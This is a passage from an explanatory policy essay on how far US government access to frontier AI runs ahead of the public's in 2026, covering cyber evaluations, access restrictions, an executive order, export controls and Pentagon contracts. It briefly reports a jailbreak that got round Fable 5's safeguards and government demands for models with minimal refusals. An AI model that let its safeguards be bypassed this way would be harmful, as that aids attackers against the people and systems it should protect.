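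It is hard to say whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in 2026. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for the best open-weight model on cyber tasks in October 2026. Before late 2025, Epoch's average lag across all subjects was 3 months, and it has since risen to 4. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, relying on outside data, put the general lag at 4 to 8 months. For planning, a range of 4 to 8 months seems more sensible than any single figure.

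### Turning months into capability

A time lead is more concrete when paired with a trend in capability. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its cyber tasks, then finds the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. This length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026, AISI estimated that it had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

If the trend holds, a lead of t months multiplies the length of tasks a model can handle by 2 to the power t/4.7. A four-month lead multiplies it by about 1.8, and a twelve-month lead by about 5.9. If the public's model could handle 16-minute tasks, a government four months ahead could handle 29-minute tasks, and a government a year ahead could handle tasks of about an hour and a half.

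This is a simple calculation, and the trend it relies on has already changed. In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the 4.7-month trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. The last column below shows what a three-month doubling time would mean, as an illustration rather than an estimate.

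| Lead | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 2.5 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 4 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times | 16 times |

The choice of trend hardly affects the estimate for a one-month lead, but it changes the estimate for a one-year lead more than fivefold. A rule that allows a government a short lead is therefore much easier to assess than one that allows a long lead.

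AISI's tests are also becoming too easy to measure the strongest models. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens partly because, without a limit, models succeed so often that it can't calculate a task length. The method measures hacking skill on small, self-contained problems, so it doesn't show how far ahead a government might be in other areas, such as political strategy.

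A fairly small lead can decide whether an attack succeeds at all, so 1.8 times the task length doesn't mean 1.8 times the power. One of AISI's simulated attacks, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts. An attacker who needs to reach step 32 gets little from a model that reliably reaches step 11. Real networks would be harder to attack, since AISI's simulated ones have no active defenders.

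### Safeguards, quantity and knowledge

A tester could measure a safeguards gap by giving the same sensitive requests to the public and government versions of a model and comparing the results. CAISI came close to this in July 2026, when it tested what the American models could do without the external filters that are on in the public versions. In one benchmark, ExploitBench, a model tries to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, scored 57, while GPT-5.5 scored 41 and GLM-5.2 scored 21.

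On capability alone, the public was 16 points behind on this benchmark. But someone whose requests GPT-5.5 blocked would have had to use GLM-5.2, which refused none of the exploit tasks in CAISI's test of its safeguards, and would have been 36 points behind. The gap may be even larger when an agency has a helpful-only model, because CAISI left in place the refusals that companies had trained into the models themselves.

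The restricted model, Mythos Preview, was not better at everything. GPT-5.5 beat it on a set of hacking puzzles, 70.5 to 65.6. Every model scored 95 or more on the three mathematics benchmarks, so those tests can no longer measure a gap.

A quantity gap is mostly a difference in budgets, and prices give a rough measure of it. AISI paid about $85 for a simulated attack that used 100 million tokens of Opus 4.6, and estimates $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. A newspaper with $1,000 could afford 11 runs with Opus 4.6, while an agency with $10 million could afford more than 117,000. The newspaper could afford about 840 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but that model did much worse on this test.

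Counting chips is a less reliable way to measure the gap. According to Epoch AI, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. A government with the newest chips could therefore have a larger share of the capacity to run agents than of raw computing power.

In AISI's tests, models were still improving at 100 million tokens per attempt, and the newest ones gained the most from a larger token budget. A test that gives every model the same small budget will therefore understate the lead of an agency that has both the newest model and plenty of money.

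Knowledge gaps are the hardest to measure, because outsiders usually learn of one only after it has closed. One rough sign is a jump in the number of software flaws that companies and researchers disclose. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports such a jump after Claude Mythos arrived, which suggests that people with early access had found many flaws before they became public. But the flaws that matter most here are those a government keeps for its own use, and disclosure counts leave them out.

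Disclosure doesn't fully close the gap. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

### The coalition test

Measuring a lead in months or multiples describes its size but doesn't show whether it is dangerous. One test meant to show this is whether a new model's owner could defeat everyone else combined if they had the previous generation of models. This might be called the coalition test. If the owner could not, refusing to share the model would risk a fight with the rest of the world that the owner would lose.

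The simplest way to measure the gap is to compare how much work each side's AI can do. Suppose a government controls a share s of all computing power, and its model does m times as much work per unit of computing power as everyone else's. The government's output is then s times m, and everyone else's is 1 minus s. The two are equal when m is (1 − s)/s.

| Government's share of computing power | Advantage (m) needed to match everyone else | Lead needed, if m doubles every 4.7 months |
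|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 31 months |
| 5% | 19 | 20 months |
| 10% | 9 | 15 months |
| 25% | 3 | 7 months |
| 50% | 1 | none |

The last column uses AISI's trend for cyber tasks, and nobody has shown that work per unit of computing power grows at the same rate. Still, the table suggests that a government with few data centres could safely hold a better model for much longer than a government with many. A government that took over a large AI company's data centres could fail the test without improving its model.

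These figures understate the risk, because they are based on the assumption that everyone else acts together. A government's opponents would first have to notice the threat and then agree to use their AI against it, and many owners of data centres would stay out of the fight or be in another country. If only a tenth of the remaining computing power opposed a government with a 5% share, the advantage the government needs would fall from 19 to 1.9. On the same borrowed trend, it would gain that advantage in a little over four months. The threshold is lower still where attack is easier than defence. The calculation also leaves out the police, the army and the government's records, which would matter a lot in any real struggle.

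A deeper problem is that m has no single value. On the short cyber tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that the closed Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. GLM-5.2 did about two and a half times as much work for the same money, so the closed model's owner would have had an m of about 0.4. The newer Mythos Preview could finish "The Last Ones", but GLM-5.2 could not get past the early steps. If every copy of GLM-5.2 stalls at the same point, adding copies does not help, and m is effectively infinite.

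AISI doesn't know whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep track of a long plan. If the problem is planning, people could perhaps get around it by dividing the attack among many copies of the model, but that probably wouldn't work if the model lacks the skill.

The sum is therefore most useful for work that splits into many similar pieces, such as reading tax records or talking to voters. It is nearly useless for code-breaking, where one discovery that nobody else can make may be enough. A better test there is whether the older models can solve the problem at all with a large budget. Someone would have to run this test before the government began relying on its lead, and would need access to the new model to know which problems to set.

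### When agencies are behind

The measures so far concern the best AI that a government could use. Most officials use something much weaker, and in many offices it is probably weaker than what the public can use.

In a survey by Amazon Web Services in late 2024, only 12% of 839 technology managers in government, education, healthcare and non-profit organisations said their organisation had adopted generative AI. Around the same time, a national survey published by the National Bureau of Economic Research found that 28% of American adults used it for work. The two figures are not directly comparable, since staff may use tools that their organisation has not adopted. Job advertisements also suggest a gap. Between 2017 and 2023, the share involving AI rose from 0.5% to 2% in the private sector but stayed near 0.25% in the public sector, where advertised pay was also much lower.

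Agencies have trouble buying AI even when they want it. They need security approval for new software, their computer systems are often old, and officials gain little from taking a risk that pays off. The General Services Administration, which buys for other federal agencies, reportedly wanted Cursor, a popular AI code editor, but had to choose another product because Cursor's maker did not plan to seek the required approval.

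The military is the large exception. Brookings Institution researchers counted $675 million in federal AI contracts by August 2023. The Defense Department supplied 82% of that money, though it normally accounts for less than half of federal IT spending. A Stanford study of budget requests for 2025 found that agencies requested an average of $270,000 for their AI offices, while the Defense Department proposed $435 million for its own.

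All these figures date from 2024 or earlier. Civilian agencies reported more than twice as many uses of AI in 2024 as in 2023, and adoption has very likely risen since, inside and outside government, so the figures are better evidence of which agencies were ahead than of how large the gap is now.

An average for "the government" would hide differences between agencies. A benefits office that is two years behind the public does not offset an intelligence agency that is six months ahead. The combination may be worse than either alone, because the civilian officials who might object to an abuse would have the weakest tools. It makes more sense to compare each agency with the people who can challenge it, such as the accountants who dispute a tax agency's decisions or the legislative committee that oversees a defence ministry. If the agency is behind, the remedy may be to help it catch up.

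### Who can see the gap

Almost all of these estimates depend on someone testing the strongest models and publishing the results. In the United States the official tester is the Commerce Department centre that assessed GLM-5.2. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

By November 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In August, the month after the GLM-5.2 report, Congress had begun asking why. Two former officials said anonymously that the White House had recently become involved and that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to one of the White House's offices. The centre had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

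Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or suppress the centre's findings. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre could report to the White House and still publish, so the end of publication is the bigger loss for the public. If officials keep testing models but don't publish the results, only the government will know how far its AI is ahead of what the public can use.

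The British institute still publishes, and many of the figures above come from it. Private evaluators could provide some of the information that is still missing, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted these evaluators' work. But the companies can limit what the evaluators see, or stop using them.

Internal models are even harder to track, because companies disclose only part of what they have. If a government gets access to one, outsiders can't know when the government's lead began until it or the company chooses to tell them.

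## Gaps made by limiting what the public gets

A government can pull ahead of its citizens in AI capability without building or buying any AI, if the public gets a new model late or loses one it already has. This happened several times in the United States in 2026. At first, companies alone decided who could use their strongest models, but by the summer the Trump administration was also involved in these decisions.

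The table lists the main episodes. Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are Anthropic's models, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are OpenAI's.

| Dates in 2026 | Restricted model | Who could use it | How long the public waited | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to 9 June | Mythos Preview | Partners that Anthropic chose | About two months for a comparable model | Quality |
| From 9 June | Mythos 5 | Selected partners, while the public had Fable 5 | No end date | Safeguards |
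| 12 to 26 June | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | No customers | 14 days | No clear government lead |
| 26 June to 1 July | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Over 100 American organisations, Mythos 5 only | 5 more days | Quality and safeguards |
| 26 June to 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 approved customers | 13 days | Quality |
| From September | Full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra | A small group of testers | No end date | Safeguards |

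### When the companies chose

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April and gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*, the company did not intend at that point to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding flaws in software, so it could help attackers as much as defenders. Defenders who got it first would have time to repair their systems before attackers had anything similar.

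That time matters because newer models can write an attack faster than most organisations can install a repair. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack on an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Anthropic's limits on access put everyone it left out at a disadvantage. *Cut Off*, by Anton Leicht, describes cybersecurity start-ups and allied governments checking the list of partners and finding only a limited selection of American corporations. OpenAI then restricted access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model of reportedly similar ability, in much the same way through its own programme, Daybreak. Axios reports that OpenAI gives unrestricted access only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

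These early restrictions may not have put the government ahead. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* that the two companies decided which firms and agencies could use their most powerful models. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised ethical and safety concerns about AI in war, and Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, Anthropic's family of models. A software company that Anthropic had approved may well have had better AI than some federal departments.

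On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic said at the launch that both are the same underlying model, but with some safeguards lifted in Mythos 5. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 doesn't respond to prompts about security, biology, chemistry or distillation (training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers), and it gives worse answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI.

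The result was a safeguards gap. Anthropic planned to offer Mythos 5 to more vetted users but told Axios that it had no clear timeline. A gap in model quality ends when the company releases the better model, but the public already has the model in this case, so the safeguards gap has no such end point.

### The executive order of 2 June

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order Trump signed on 2 June, gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with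 officials to choose those partners.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model. News reports often described the period as up to 30 days before public release, but the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does. For example, the government could receive a model on 1 March and its partners on 31 March, and the public could still be waiting in September.

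The order also leaves open what officials may do with a model during those 30 days. It mentions "use" requirements, along with rules on confidentiality and intellectual property, but it does not restrict the government to testing.

The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compares the signed order with a rejected draft from May, which would have given the government a longer lead of up to 90 days. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. If cyber ability follows the trend AISI measured, a 90-day lead would let the government's model handle tasks about 1.6 times as long as the partners' model could, compared with about 1.2 times for a 30-day lead.

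The order is voluntary on paper. Under one clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, nevertheless describes the classified benchmarks and the government's review period as significant institutional machinery. The clause against licensing also covers only what that section authorises, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Those powers include export control, which the government used ten days later.

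A company that the government leaves off the list of partners would have trouble challenging the decision under the order, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

### The directive of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would have to switch both models off for all customers. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

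National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the ban the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. It also explains why the ban was hard to confine to foreigners. Many companies build a model into their own software, which sends it requests automatically. Any of them might have a foreign employee or contractor whose requests reached the model without a login at Anthropic.

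Dean Ball, a former White House official, pointed out in The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5* that Americans might have to prove their citizenship to use such models. Such checks would have spared American users in June. But they would also give officials a ready-made way to cut off a chosen group without affecting anyone else, and such a narrow ban is likely to meet less resistance.

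The government did not explain its security concern in the letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor software flaws that were already known, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the American government, AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none had found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities.

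Anthropic conceded that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for now. It argues in Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals* that recalling any model with a narrow jailbreak would in effect stop every frontier company from releasing anything. Days earlier, the company had called for stronger oversight, including ways to block models that pose catastrophic risks, so it was objecting to the evidence and process in this case, not to the power to block models.

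Officials were worried about more than one jailbreak. LB.ua's *Влада США дозволила Anthropic надати доступ до потужної ШІ-моделі Mythos 5* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on Reuters reporting, attributes the administration's approach to fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. The intelligence agencies of five countries had also warned that AI capable of destructive attacks on governments and businesses was only months away.

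Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford and former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the government's action. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that he reviewed an analysis of research on Fable 5 and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. If he is right, the directive took a tool from American defenders while leaving attackers about as well equipped as before.

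The public evidence favours the critics, but much of it comes from people with a stake in the outcome. Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer, wrote the analysis that Stamos read, and Stamos works for an AI security company. The government may have had a classified reason that it could not put in a letter. Punishing Anthropic for their quarrel over military use is unlikely to have been its only motive, because OpenAI, which had a less contentious relationship with the administration, had to limit its own model two weeks later.

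The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. This could mean that Fable 5 had a real weakness and Anthropic dealt with it, or that the government used the ban to win concessions.

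For the first two weeks, the directive did not clearly give the government's side a lead, because Anthropic's partners lost Mythos 5 when the public lost Fable 5. The partners could presumably go back to Mythos Preview, though, which the directive did not cover. The gap opened on 26 June, when the government let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again. For five days, a power company on that list could use Mythos 5, while an outside researcher checking the power grid's security could not use even Fable 5.

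### Government-approved customers

The same day, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers approved by the administration, which OpenAI did not name. The company had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch, and had given officials details of its partners, according to the Reuters report in TechCentral.

OpenAI said Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and did not claim that the model had crossed the company's threshold for dangerous capabilities. But it said Sol could pose unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools. OpenAI accepted the limit as a short-term step and worried about the developers, businesses, security professionals and foreign partners who would have to wait. Sam Altman, its chief executive, thought extensive safety testing was reasonable but said, "I just don't like the idea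 of the government picking the customers."

American officials said early access let them look for threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before a model spread widely. That is a reason for the government to test models early, but not for 20 customers to have the model before everyone else, unless those customers used the time to repair something the rest of the public relies on. OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, so the delay was short.

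On 17 July, two sources told CNBC that the White House had begun to dictate which organisations could use new frontier models. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, Constantin (2026) summarises the change as a requirement that the government approve the Glasswing and Daybreak partner lists. The White House says participation is voluntary, and an official denied that it approves releases.

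These accounts are compatible if a company sends officials its list before launch and drops any name they object to, because the administration then chooses the customers without formally approving anything. After 12 June, a company would have a strong reason to cooperate. But the claim that the administration dictates the lists rests on two anonymous sources, and nobody has published lists that would show how often officials changed them.

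The kind of gap depends on who chooses the firms that get early access. A company that picks its own partners creates a gap between those firms and everyone else, and its reasons may be commercial. If officials pick them, the favoured firms join the government's side of the gap and have a reason to stay on good terms with it. A bank that expects to lose early access if it criticises the administration may keep quiet even if no official threatens it.

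### A framework nobody can read

On 1 August, the administration finished the framework that the June order required. Two days later, Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that officials would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

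*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) recounts that the White House showed the framework to a selected group of technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right then asked the White House to publish it, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The coalition argues that the secrecy entrenches the largest labs. A large lab that knows the rules can plan a launch around them, while a small one may learn that its model needs review only after promising it to customers.

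There are reasons to keep part of such a system secret. If the government published its exact tests, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign intelligence services could learn which hacking skills worried American officials most. The June order therefore requires the benchmark to be classified, but it does not require secrecy for the rest of the framework. Officials could publish the criteria for choosing partners, the time limits and any right of appeal without revealing the tests.

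The trusted partner programme was just as obscure. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* says a place in it may be among the most sought-after in corporate America. Companies that don't know the criteria can't apply properly, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are choosing the firms that most need to defend themselves or those with the best connections.

In September, OpenAI again limited a model's functions when it began to release GPT-6 Astra, which it classed as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk under its own rules. As with Mythos 5, the public version lacks the model's most sensitive abilities. It refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said it would at first limit the full cyber functions to a small group of testers. The company planned to widen access through Daybreak, so the size of the gap depends partly on who can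 join that programme.

In early December, administration officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss an accord on controlling their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and aimed to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January 2027. These measures could make the models safer, but they don't address who gets early access to them.

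### Gold Eagle

The June order also required a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched on 14 July as Gold Eagle. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) describes how it works. Companies and agencies use AI to scan software for flaws and report what they find. The clearinghouse checks that the flaws are real and keeps teams from duplicating work. Engineers from government and industry then decide which flaws are most urgent and fix them.

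The case for this is strong when no particular person or company owns the software. Volunteers with little time or money maintain much of the open-source software that other programs rely on. In 2021 a single bug in such software exposed hundreds of millions of devices to hacking. If AI finds thousands of flaws at once, those volunteers will need help deciding which to fix first.

Gold Eagle creates a knowledge gap, because its members know about flaws that the public doesn't. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since announcing a flaw before anyone has fixed it would help attackers. The gap should close as the repairs come out. But according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), Gold Eagle coordinates repairs and has no power to order them. A company could therefore leave a known flaw open for months without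 its customers knowing.

The White House declined to name the companies involved. At the launch, it also had not said which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day or how the sensitive data would be protected. A collection of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to foreign hackers, and could also be useful to any of the participating agencies, which include the Pentagon. SC Media reports that Anthropic has promised federal officials advance access to its threat intelligence. In December, the companies' private warnings about encryption also reached the government before the public.

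Reports differ on whether Gold Eagle also controls access to models. Constantin says the administration used it to take over the choice of customers. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) treats the clearinghouse and the review of frontier models as separate. The order supports that reading, since it sets them up in different sections with different deadlines. But the same departments have leading roles in both, so a company dealing with one would probably find it hard to ignore the other.

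### Which agencies used the restricted models

Officials who test a model learn what it can do, but they gain a capability only if they can use it for their own work. Much of the known government access in 2026 was for testing. American agencies helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and the British institute tested Mythos Preview.

There is also some evidence of government use. Axios reported that OpenAI's unrestricted cyber models went to government partners. *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reported that government agencies were among the more than 100 institutions that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June. The June order also told the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier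 models where appropriate. If officials follow through, the programme would narrow the gap for some of the least protected organisations as well as strengthen the federal government.

After the release of Fable 5.1, Teresa Carlson, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, said that any agency needing FedRAMP High could use it. FedRAMP High is a strict security approval for cloud services that handle sensitive but unclassified federal data. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* also reports that she said Mythos would be available "on the high side", which usually means on classified systems. The Pentagon was still fighting the company in court at the time, so access probably varied a lot between departments.

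None of these accounts names an agency that used Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 or an unrestricted OpenAI model for its own work, or describes what the work was. So they don't show whether the restrictions gave an advantage to a department protecting its payroll system or to an intelligence agency looking for ways into other people's networks. Those outcomes would have very different implications for the checks on government.

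### Scarce computing power

A company may have reasons besides security to ration its best model. Leicht argues that a shortage of computing power will limit access, even if nobody in government asks for it. A software company can sell another copy of a program at almost no cost, but every answer from an AI model uses chips that could have served someone else. Leicht describes Anthropic as so short of capacity that it was looking for space in less busy data centres, including one that belonged to its rival xAI.

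Models get cheaper to run, but Leicht thinks this won't solve the problem for anyone who needs the best one. A model as good as Mythos may be very cheap next year, but the frontier model that replaces Mythos will cost more than Mythos did. A cheap equivalent of last year's model is of limited use if attackers and competitors have the newest one.

A government could open a large quantity gap by reserving a small share of a company's computing capacity, without the public noticing much. In an invented example, a company can supply 1 trillion tokens a day to 100 million users, or 10,000 tokens each. Its next model needs five times as much computing power per token, so each user now gets 2,000. If the government reserves a tenth of the capacity, each user's share falls only to 1,800, but the government gets 20 billion tokens a day, as much as 11 million users. Real users differ widely in how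 much they use, but they would still be far more likely to complain about the 8,000 tokens lost to the new model than about the 200 lost to the government.

Scarcity can also put governments at a disadvantage. When companies sell to whoever pays most, a bank or a large technology firm may outbid a civilian agency. Leicht expects governments that are not used to paying millions for AI subscriptions to do badly. The American government could avoid this problem by claiming priority. He suggests that it might give American firms first refusal on American AI, much as an earlier proposal would have done for American buyers of advanced chips. The government could use the same argument to put federal agencies ahead of other American buyers.

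He adds a commercial reason for restriction. Companies that trail the frontier by six to nine months, such as China's DeepSeek, reportedly owe part of their success to distillation, which requires large numbers of answers from the leading models. A developer that has only six months to earn back its research costs before rivals copy its model will want to know who its customers are and limit what they can do. Such limits would also affect a university studying the model's behaviour, because it too needs to ask many questions.

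Leicht expects these pressures to produce a queue. The national security agencies would get a new model first, then trusted defenders, and then firms that could pass strict identity checks. Everyone else would use it through chatbots and other limited products, and would get full access only after the next model had entered the queue. The public would always be about one generation behind, even though it eventually got every model.

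He wrote this before the administration had settled on a policy, and he was partly right, since officials did become involved in choosing the first users. But the public went without Fable 5 for less than three weeks and waited less than two weeks for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic offered Fable 5 to developers as well as through its chatbot. Full public access was still common in the summer of 2026, at least for work outside the blocked subjects.

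The causes of rationing may become harder to tell apart. A company that lacks the chips to serve everyone loses little by agreeing to a security restriction, so it will resist less when officials ask for a delay. It can also present the shortage as caution. To find out which reason was decisive, outsiders would need to know how much computing power the company had free at launch, and companies rarely publish that.

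## Gaps made by what a government builds, buys or takes over

The NSA seems to have used Anthropic's restricted models for more than testing. In early June 2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a report that the agency was using Mythos to attack other computer networks and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. Less than three weeks later, parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 because of White House limits, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

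If the first report is right, the agency had a kind of help from the model's makers that few approved banks or power companies are likely to get. A government can gain this kind of lead without taking anything from the public. It can order special versions of commercial models, connect them to its own data, build computing centres, or use its legal powers over companies.

### Models made for government

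The US military's versions of AI tools began as commercial products. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the prototypes built under those contracts became the basis of the AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks.

Anthropic had announced its Claude Gov models a month earlier, and only agencies that work in classified environments can use them. Anthropic says they refuse less often when handling classified information and are better with intelligence documents, languages important to national security, and cybersecurity data. It also says they passed the same safety tests as its other models. The models create a safeguards gap and probably a small quality gap, in subjects where outsiders can't compare them.

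Anthropic sells a separate product, Claude for Government, for sensitive but unclassified work. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that under a deal announced in October 2026, all three branches of the federal government and the states can buy it at a discount. A court or a legislative committee can therefore get the unclassified product, but it can get Claude Gov only if it works on classified systems.

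The other companies differed on safeguards. In *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, Albergotti (2026) reported in February that Google and xAI had removed some restrictions from their models for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff, while OpenAI offered the same ChatGPT that the public uses. Google later reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings for classified work at the government's request. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

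The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a contract document released through a lawsuit defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the phrase came from a Pentagon draft and that it rejected the wording. The Pentagon says no active contract contains it. But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and a government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then retracted that. The agreement that OpenAI signed on 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all the text under it. The document is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted models that rarely refuse requests, but only weak evidence that it got them.

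Government versions of AI tools can also be worse than public ones. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, is meant for more than 3 million people, and in August 2026 it added ChatGPT and Grok to Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Yet one official who paid for Claude at home could use it to do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official told Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) that GenAI.mil users couldn't build agents, connect the AI to their email or reach it through an API, which lets other software use a model.

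The twelvefold difference is the estimate of one official, who gave specific reasons for it. The official had capable models at work but lacked the software around them. Staff on classified systems may be better off, because Google's deal for classified work includes API access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the Pentagon stopped using all of Anthropic's products late in 2026, after a long dispute over permitted uses. Ordinary customers could then use Claude models that officers could not use at work.

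### Government data

A government with exactly the same model as its citizens can get better answers by giving the model information that they don't have. For example, analysts used the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir runs, to view satellite images and drone footage. They then passed the material to language models that helped identify targets and write summaries for commanders. Ubiratã Online's *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic* attributes this description to former officials and contractors who spoke to the BBC.

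An agency can let a model look up records while it works. The advantage from the data then belongs to whoever holds the records, and the agency can change suppliers without losing it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September 2026 that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved away from Anthropic and that Maven had moved months before. The BBC's sources said the military was still using Claude in some operations until shortly before the final cut-off, so the change was slower than Michael's account suggests. The Pentagon kept its satellite images and drone footage whichever company's model it used.

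The agency could instead train a model further on its records, so that the model absorbs some of what they contain. Outsiders could not find this advantage by testing the public version. The agency would also have a lasting reason not to release the model, because people might be able to extract secrets from it.

Only the state can lawfully demand every citizen's tax return or intercept foreign military communications. Some other kinds of data are easier to get outside government. Large companies have plenty of personal data, and anyone with enough money can buy satellite images.

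### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. It aims to speed up science by combining the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI in one system, according to the department's *Artificial Intelligence* page. People have compared it with the Manhattan Project, but so far it is a collection of research projects, not an attempt to build one very powerful model.

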